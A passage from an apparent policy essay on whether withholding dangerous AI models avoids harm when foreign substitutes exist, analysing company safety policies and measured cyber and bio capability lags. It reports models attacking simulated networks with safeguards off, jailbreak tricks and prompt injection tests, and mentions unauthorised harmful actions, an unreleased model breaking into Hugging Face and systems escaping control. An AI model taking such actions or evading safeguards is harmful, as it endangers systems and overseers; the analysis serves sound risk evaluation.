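The calculation also shows how much harm the laboratory avoids for each use it gives up. In the top row, it avoids $90,000 of harm by giving up 500,000 uses, or 18 cents per use. In the middle row, it avoids $20,000 by giving up 800,000, or 2.5 cents per use. Someone who cares a lot about market share and someone who cares mostly about safety could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether 2.5 cents is enough, but they would know they were arguing about values and not about where the users go.

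Small uncertainties in s and k produce a large uncertainty in the leakage rate. If s is between 0.5 and 0.9 and k is between 0.5 and 1.2, the leakage rate could be anywhere from 25% to 108%. At 25%, restraint prevents three-quarters of the harm, and at 108% it does slightly more harm than good. A general impression that foreign models are "pretty close" and that "a lot of people" would switch is therefore too vague to be much use.

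This simple version counts users who don't switch to a foreign model as harmless, although many of them would switch to another domestic model, which can also do harm. Suppose 30% of use moves abroad, 50% moves to a domestic competitor, and both alternatives are as harmful as the withheld model. Restraint then avoids only 20% of the harm, as in the middle row, but the country loses 30% of the use instead of 80%. The company loses as many customers as before. A national rule that also restrained the competitor would avoid 70% of the harm if everyone who would have switched to the competitor stopped using such models, but some of them would presumably go abroad.

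s·U covers market share, but not other kinds of position, such as technical lead or status. It also leaves out the benefits that users lose, which for a medical model could outweigh everything else.

### Criminals and ordinary users

Criminals and ordinary customers need separate calculations. Criminals do nearly all of the harm from misuse, but they are a small group and don't behave like other users. Ordinary customers account for most of the use lost to foreign models.

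If 10,000 of the same million monthly uses would come from criminals, with an expected harm of $10 each, and ordinary uses do no harm, the total expected harm is still $100,000. When the laboratory withholds the model, 30% of ordinary use moves to a foreign model. Criminals are more determined, so 95% of their use moves, and the foreign model is nine-tenths as harmful when they use it. The leakage rate is therefore 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and withholding the model avoids only 14.5% of the harm.

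An analyst who treated all users as one group would see about 31% of all use move abroad, multiply by 0.9, and get a leakage rate of about 28%. That would suggest that holding back the release avoided 72% of the harm, about five times the true figure.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the foreign model is cheap and good at routine programming, so 80% of ordinary use moves to it, but it is poor at finding software flaws and does only a tenth as much harm per criminal use. If 95% of criminal use still moves, the leakage rate is 9.5%. The country loses about 800,000 uses a month and avoids about nine-tenths of the harm. Those who warn about lost position and those who expect lower risk are then both right, which an average over all users would not show.

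Safeguards reduce the harm that holding back a release could avoid. If the model would refuse most criminals' requests, U and h for criminals are already small. As far as misuse goes, a developer with very good safeguards therefore has less reason to hold back than a careless developer with the same model. A developer who releases open weights can't rely on this, because users can remove the safeguards.

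The calculation also needs a separate line for people who defend computer systems. For them h is negative, because every use makes the world a little safer, so withholding the model from them does harm. This is the argument for a limited release, which would give defenders access and exclude criminals, provided that the company can tell them apart.

### Models that misbehave on their own

When the worry is a model that acts without authorisation, k must be the foreign model's rate of harmful faults divided by the withheld model's, not a ratio of their abilities. Suppose the withheld model takes a seriously harmful, unauthorised action once in 10,000 tasks, and a foreign model with identical scores on every test of ability does so once in 100,000 tasks, with similar consequences. Then k is 0.1, and even if 80% of customers switch to the foreign model, only 8% of the avoided harm (0.8 × 0.1)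 comes back.

The foreign model might instead be just as faulty, in which case k is 1 and the leakage rate is 80%, or it might be worse. But a finding that two models are equally good at programming is no evidence that they go wrong equally often. People who cite near parity as a reason not to withhold a misbehaving model are using a measure of ability when they should be using k.

Much of this danger also arises inside laboratories, where hardly any displacement occurs. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, no foreign laboratory had to take over those runs. For such runs, s is close to zero, so the leakage rate is close to zero however good the foreign models are.

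This can fail if followers respond to a pause by hurrying and cutting corners. The leader's restraint would then raise the followers' accident rate, and the calculation would have to include that increase.

### When the substitute arrives

The calculation so far assumes that the substitute is available from the first day. More often, a follower is some months behind, and withholding the model may also slow the follower down.

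Suppose the follower needs L more months at its normal speed to match the withheld model. While the leader withholds it, the follower has less of the leader's work to draw on and loses a fraction d of its normal progress. Each month it does only 1 − d months' worth of normal work, so it matches the withheld model after L/(1 − d) months. If L is 5, that takes 5 months with no slowdown. It takes 10 months if the follower loses half its normal progress, which is roughly what ChinaTalk's estimate of the drafting effect would imply.

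This assumes that the leader withholds the model for the whole period. If the leader releases it after T months, the follower has done T·(1 − d) months' worth of work by then and does the rest at full speed, so the substitute arrives after L + d·T months. With the same lag and slowdown, if the leader released the model after 4 months, the substitute would arrive in month 7.

A year of restraint combines these two parts. Before the substitute arrives, restraint avoids 90% of the harm and cedes half the use (the top row of the table). Afterward, it avoids 20% of the harm and cedes 80% of the use (the middle row). If the follower doesn't slow down, the substitute arrives after 5 months, and over the year the leader avoids 5.9 months' worth of harm while ceding 8.1 months' worth of use. If the follower loses half its progress, the substitute arrives after 10 months, and the leader avoids 9.4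 months' worth of harm while ceding 6.6 months' worth of use. Restraint therefore avoids more harm and cedes less use when the follower depends on the leader.

The right decision can also change while the model is being held back. In this example, the case for each further month of waiting becomes much weaker once the substitute arrives. If the substitute were the more dangerous one from the bottom row, waiting any longer would increase the harm. A developer would therefore have to redo the calculation whenever a close substitute appeared.

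Harm that the laboratory avoids this year may happen next year, when the model comes out, unless someone uses the delay to guard against it.

### Carbon leakage and marginal risk

The word "leakage" comes from climate economics, where economists have argued over the same problem for decades. If one country taxes carbon emissions, its steelworks may lose orders to competitors in countries without the tax. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. In the simplest case, it has the same two parts as the calculation for AI: the share of production that moves abroad, and the emissions per tonne of foreign steel relative to steel made at home.

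*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion, 2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies of leakage, the share of a country's emissions cut that is offset by increases abroad. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. On those figures, a country that cuts its emissions alone keeps most of the benefit. The estimates come from economic models, though, so they depend on assumptions about trade.

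The average of 14% shows that leakage can be real without defeating the policy, but there isn't much reason to expect the same rate for AI. A steel company needs furnaces, ore and ships to replace a rival's output, while a customer may be able to replace Claude by changing a few lines of code, as long as the new supplier has spare computers. That suggests a higher s for AI. On the other hand, a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while a foreign model may be much less dangerous than the withheld one, or more dangerous.

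Branger and Quirion also looked at border adjustments, which charge importers for the carbon in foreign goods. These lowered average leakage to 6%, and in some estimates it fell below zero, meaning that emissions abroad fell too. A ban on Chinese models in American companies would be a rough equivalent. It might keep ordinary customers from switching, but it would do little about criminals, who account for most of the harm and would ignore the Entity List. The drafting effect is closer to negative leakage, because the leader's restraint directly holds back development abroad.

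The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that people were judging such models by everything a criminal could do with them, including things the criminal could already do with a search engine. They proposed measuring only the risk that a release adds. An analyst would first specify the threat, then estimate the existing risk without open models and assess the existing defences. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

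They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of this, and that the research didn't yet show how large the marginal risk was for most kinds of misuse. When they tried the method themselves, they judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, and the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. The judgement about software flaws was reasonable for early 2024 models, but it shouldn't be applied to those of late 2026, because findings about marginal risk go out of date as quickly as claims of near parity.

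The US government used this approach in July 2024. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, compared open weights with closed models and other existing technology. The agency concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions then, or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government keep watching for signs of danger.

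The harm avoided in the calculation, U·h·(1 − s·k), is a kind of marginal risk that counts only foreign models as alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues use a wider baseline that includes closed models, websites and books. Marginal risk can support either releasing a model or holding it back, though people usually cite it to argue for release. If the foreign substitute is poor at the harmful task, the marginal risk of releasing the better model is high.

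### The same test in company policies

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a written policy on dangerous models that makes some of the company's duties depend on what its competitors do.

When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the other developer's.

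The condition about overall risk is roughly equivalent to a leakage rate near 100%. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses to help with an attack, and 95 out of 100 hackers then get the same help from a rival. The refusals prevent only 5% of the harm, so dropping them would add little harm. If only 20 out of 100 got that help, dropping the refusals would add a great deal of harm, even though a rival had released a dangerous model. So a rival's release shouldn't be enough by itself to trigger the clause. OpenAI would need evidence about where the hackers went for help and how well they did with it.

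The limit on severe harm might also allow an adjustment that led to many more ordinary frauds and break-ins, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. By then, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. Neither event has much to do with the danger the clause addresses, since neither depended on a rival releasing anything.

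Anthropic changed its position more openly. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the next danger threshold, or if the safeguards required above that threshold were in place. Competitors' actions were not part of this test, although Anthropic had always said it might revise its commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

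Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February and dropped its promise to hold back in all such cases. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the calculation's terms, Anthropic expected a high leakage rate, possibly above 100%.

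Another reason for the change had nothing to do with competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to admit it. The thresholds were also hard to apply. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the available biology tests could neither demonstrate a high risk nor rule one out.

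Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The promises about competitors are in an appendix, and the two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

One of them applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if there is strong evidence that *every* competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then at least match their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does.

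That leaves out the case where Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, though it says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing anyway. In the note on version 3.1 on its page about the policy, Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The clause about having a lead resembles the calculation with time in it, because restraint achieves most while no substitute is near. But the clause depends only on L, the lag, and not on s or k. Anthropic's duty would end if a competitor were about to build an equally capable model, even if few users would switch to that model or it had excellent safeguards, although the other promise might then apply. The competitor's nationality makes no difference either. OpenAI could end the duty just as Moonshot could, so the rule concerns Anthropic's position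 in the industry, not America's position in the world.

The clause also fits misuse much better than accidents. The danger in automating AI research lies largely inside the laboratory, where displacement is close to zero. If Anthropic's own systems might escape its control, they are no less dangerous because OpenAI has similar ones. Anthropic can reply that a company that falls behind loses its influence over everyone else's safety. This may be true, but it is a claim about what Anthropic would do with its position later, and it doesn't show that another company's systems would cause the harm Anthropic avoids today.

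Amodei is firmer on one point in his November essay, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He mentions no exception for competitors.

Under the policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because of automation. If an ordinary year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would equal two ordinary years and multiply the scale by about 81.

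METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

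On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that a day earlier Anthropic had written in a published document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

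Anthropic may therefore be close to satisfying the first half of the clause about having a lead. The second half looks much harder to satisfy because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the clause probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

Anthropic postponed training anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that the company did it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay went further than the company's written promise. The article also notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. This pattern is roughly what one would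 expect from a company that thinks restraint works better when everyone takes part, although Amodei also says that a short wait is enough to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much less forgiving. He describes the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else released one first. He thanks the company for admitting this in advance, but says that it broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. If he is right, the change has a cost that a calculation for one model would miss. Competitors are more likely to hold back when they believe that others will, and an abandoned promise gives them less reason to believe it.

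### Small steps that add up

The most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Each developer compares its new model with what is already available, finds that it adds only a little risk, and releases it. The next developer makes the same comparison against a more dangerous baseline. TuttoTech reports that some observers fear Anthropic's more flexible policy might let risk rise gradually in this way, without any single moment that causes alarm.

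Suppose laboratories A and B are equally popular, and A has a model on sale with an expected harm of 1 per use. B has a new model with a harm of 1.1. If B withholds it, all B's users go to A, so s is 1 and k is 1/1.1. The leakage rate is 91%, which means B would lose all its customers to avoid only 9% of the harm. B therefore releases the model. A then has a model with a harm of 1.21, makes the same calculation, and releases it too. After ten such releases, the harm per use is about 2.6 times the original level, though at every step the developer could truthfully say that holding back would have achieved very little.

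Each laboratory's calculation is correct, but it treats the other laboratory's behaviour as fixed, when the other is behaving that way for the same reason. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. But another company's release may have been avoidable, and may have happened partly because Anthropic's last model made releasing seem acceptable or because the company learned from that model how to build its own.

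How much this matters depends on whether the other side is responding to American releases. If Moonshot would release the same models on the same dates whatever American laboratories did, its models are part of the baseline, and an American company would be wrong to ignore them. If Moonshot gets much of its progress from following American models, each American release raises the baseline that is later used to justify the next one. The calculation for a single model leaves out this effect, so it makes restraint look less useful than it is.

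There are several proposed remedies, and the companies' own policies contain early forms of most of them.

One option is to report the total risk as well as the added risk. Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledging when a model poses significant total risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish a comparison with competitors, explain how that affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures would make a rise in total risk visible but wouldn't prevent it.

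A company can also make the decision to proceed harder. At Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role in that decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can't approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve it too. That gives more people a chance to object, but they would still be looking at one small increase in risk at a time unless someone showed them the total.

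A developer can also freeze the baseline. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a team with the model could do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise," so later models, whoever made them, don't raise the baseline. In the example with laboratories A and B, a rule that nobody may exceed twice the original harm would permit seven releases and block the eighth.

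A frozen baseline may lead a company to withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already free to download, so that withholding it protects almost nobody. Marginal risk avoids this problem because it takes into account the models already available. A frozen baseline seems better suited to deciding when governments should act together than whether one company should withhold one model.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective sets a different kind of limit. If two developers both followed such a rule, neither could use the other to justify weakening its safeguards, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. A third developer without the rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition also applies only to safeguards, so the models themselves could keep getting more dangerous.

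Binding all developers at once would address the cause, because a laboratory that holds back would not lose its users to one that won't. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which frontier developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. It also recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Within one country, a law could bind all developers and would immediately reduce leakage between domestic competitors. Binding developers across borders requires an international agreement. Until there is one, a country that freezes its own baseline still has to account for the models that other countries release.

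## How close foreign substitutes are, capability by capability

Both k and L in the calculation depend on what people want the model to do. Published estimates for 2026 put Chinese models three months to a year behind the best American ones. Part of that spread is measurement error, and much of the rest is because testers looked at different abilities. Chinese models are far closer on some abilities than on others.

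### General ability

One way to measure a foreign model's lag is to find when an American model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored 145.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on its release in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, just under seven months earlier. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

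The estimated lag for any single model is rough. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2 Thinking's score runs from 142.8 to 147.0. According to Epoch, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals about three and a half months of progress.

Other estimates fall on both sides of Epoch's average. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In a report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, which is wide enough to be hard to prove wrong.

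The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when ability matches difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

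CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and gave it 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be roughly level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as models that were two months old. The results from the two sets of tests differ mostly on particular kinds of work. V4 Pro came within about six points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests and two science tests. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it scored about 32% to GPT-5.5's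 71%.

In June, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Z.ai rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

CAISI reported that Chinese models were losing ground, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, in which the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI is also part of the government of one of the two competing countries, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench because it is private. In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and keeping PortBench private makes it hard for laboratories to train models on its questions.

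The measured lag also depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weights five fields equally, so hacking counts for a fifth of the score. A criminal or a company that wants a coding assistant would choose different weights and get a different lag.

### What distorts the estimates

Nearly all these lags are measured between public releases, but laboratories may finish a model long before they release it. If an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese laboratory releases an equally capable model in September, the published lag is four months, although eight months have passed since the American model was finished. Chinese models therefore look closer than they are when American companies hold models back. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, which shortens any lag measured from its general release by about four months.

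Which date to use depends on the danger. Release dates are the right ones for misuse, because a criminal can't use a model that is still inside the laboratory. The date when the laboratory finished the model matters more for accidents during development and for judging who is ahead in research. An open model's launch date can also mislead, because the weights may come out later. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so anyone who wanted to run it privately had to wait until after the launch.

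Laboratories can also train their models specifically for the benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. It adds that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because its scores directly affect its share price. If domestic and foreign laboratories all do this, both sides' public scores are inflated, and the comparison is skewed only to the extent that one side does it more.

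Old tests can understate the gap between models even when nobody trains for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the leaders are close to full marks, followers catch up on the test whether or not they catch up at anything else. This is a good reason to distrust gaps stated in per cent. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence said Chinese models had narrowed the gap to 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure compares a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 83.4 for an Anthropic model on one set of tests. It can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly the leaders had been gaining on that set. V4 Pro had tied with GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics contests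 while trailing it by eight months overall.

The difference in ability between two countries' models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Epoch found that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year on its index, while the reasoning models that now lead improved by 14. A follower seven months behind is 3.5 points back at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. Some of the disagreement over whether China is falling behind may arise because some people measure the gap in months and others measure it in ability.

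### Cyberattack

Of the dangerous abilities, hacking has the best measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks require anything from some technical background to more than ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

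On a longer exercise, in which a model must work through a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has less confidence in this result because it has fewer such exercises. From the two results together, it estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

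CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, compared with six months overall, so Chinese models are not always further behind on hacking than they are overall. But those four months included April, when two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less dangerous until it makes the same jump, and AISI cautions that the lag doesn't predict when that will happen.

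GLM-5.3 followed in August. Zhipu announced that the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate hacking index but still more than half a year behind the closed models.

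| Tester | Model | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 |
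| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Kimi K3: good for customers, poor for attackers

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two exercises.

The first was ExploitBench. The model gets a version of V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, with one of 41 real flaws in it, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for each stage it reaches, from crashing the engine up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American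 models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the American models were not named.

Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This gap matters more than the overall score because an attacker gains little from the earlier stages without this last one.

The second exercise was the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small,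 weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had a route built in for the attacker and no defenders, so the results probably overstate how well every model would do against a real network.

These tests were preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Still, a 44-point difference is far too large for a small sample to explain.

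On ordinary work, Kimi K3 was much closer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, but Kimi K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's index and first in a ranking of models that build web pages. Cloutier and colleagues, who lacked Moonshot's incentive to favor the model, thought Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

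Clark, in *Import AI 465*, is more doubtful. He calls Kimi K3's scores exceptionally strong but suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to the benchmarks and made it somewhat worse at other tasks. He also thinks open models sometimes lack the best closed models' ability to generalise. That could explain why open models fall further behind in long attacks, where each step depends on the one before.

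The Decoder suggests another reason for the weak hacking scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. If Moonshot did, it would have collected many good answers about programming but very few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block most requests for help with it. This explanation fits the scores, but the tests don't show that Moonshot copied anything.

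CAISI had found the same pattern in late 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93% to 92%, but far lower on a set of hacking tasks, 40% to 74%.

Kimi K3 was therefore a nearly perfect substitute in July for a company that builds websites, but a poor one for a criminal who needed a new way to break into Chrome. An American laboratory that had withheld its best model that month might have lost a lot of business to Moonshot while keeping the model's most dangerous abilities out of reach. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed near-frontier performance, cost and the freedom to customise among the reasons American firms adopt Chinese models.

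### What changed in the autumn

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reversed the pattern. It came within three points of Mythos 5 on the hacking test that Colville cites. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. If both results hold up, hackers would find K3.1 Pro a closer substitute than office workers would, even though Moonshot filtered hacking material out of its training data.

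One test can't settle this, and a joint examination like the one Kimi K3 went through would be much stronger evidence. But the result is consistent with the lag AISI reported. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the weights of K3.1 Pro followed in early November, almost five months later.

American models had improved again by then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network that AISI built with a security company. They did not deliberately include a route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

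AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results also cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how far a Chinese model would get. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. But followers could take longer to match a jump as large as the one from Sol to Astra, or a single clever release could close the gap sooner.

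### Biology, and what safeguards add

For biological weapons, the public evidence is much thinner. In the report translated by Huxiu, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. That suggests even an old Chinese model knows a worrying amount, but it doesn't show how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in this area. The science tests on which V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 don't show this either, because answering exam questions is different from making a pathogen.

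The evidence on how readily the models answer is better. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer counted as a safeguard failure even if following it would ruin the experiment.

On hacking, refusals depended largely on how the request was put. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it the ordinary ExploitBench tasks, which state no bad intent. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the joint test. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI then asked again.

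As with any open-weight model, people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

A separate risk to honest users is that an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over the model working on it. None of the published attacks CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open models but less well than the closed American ones. The House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss these security differences.

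Safeguards can decide whether k is above or below 1. In the simulated network attack, the two strongest American models succeeded 65% of the time on average with their safeguards off, and Kimi K3 succeeded 10% of the time. If none of them had safeguards, k for this sort of attack would be about 0.15. If the American safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, the American models would succeed for only 6.5% of attackers, Kimi K3 would still succeed for 10%, and k would be about 1.5. The models would be equally dangerous if the American safeguards stopped about 85% of attackers. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off, so their results don't show whether the public versions are more or less dangerous than Kimi K3.

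For the Chrome attacks, k looks close to zero, although a true success rate of a few per cent could also produce no successes in 41 attempts.

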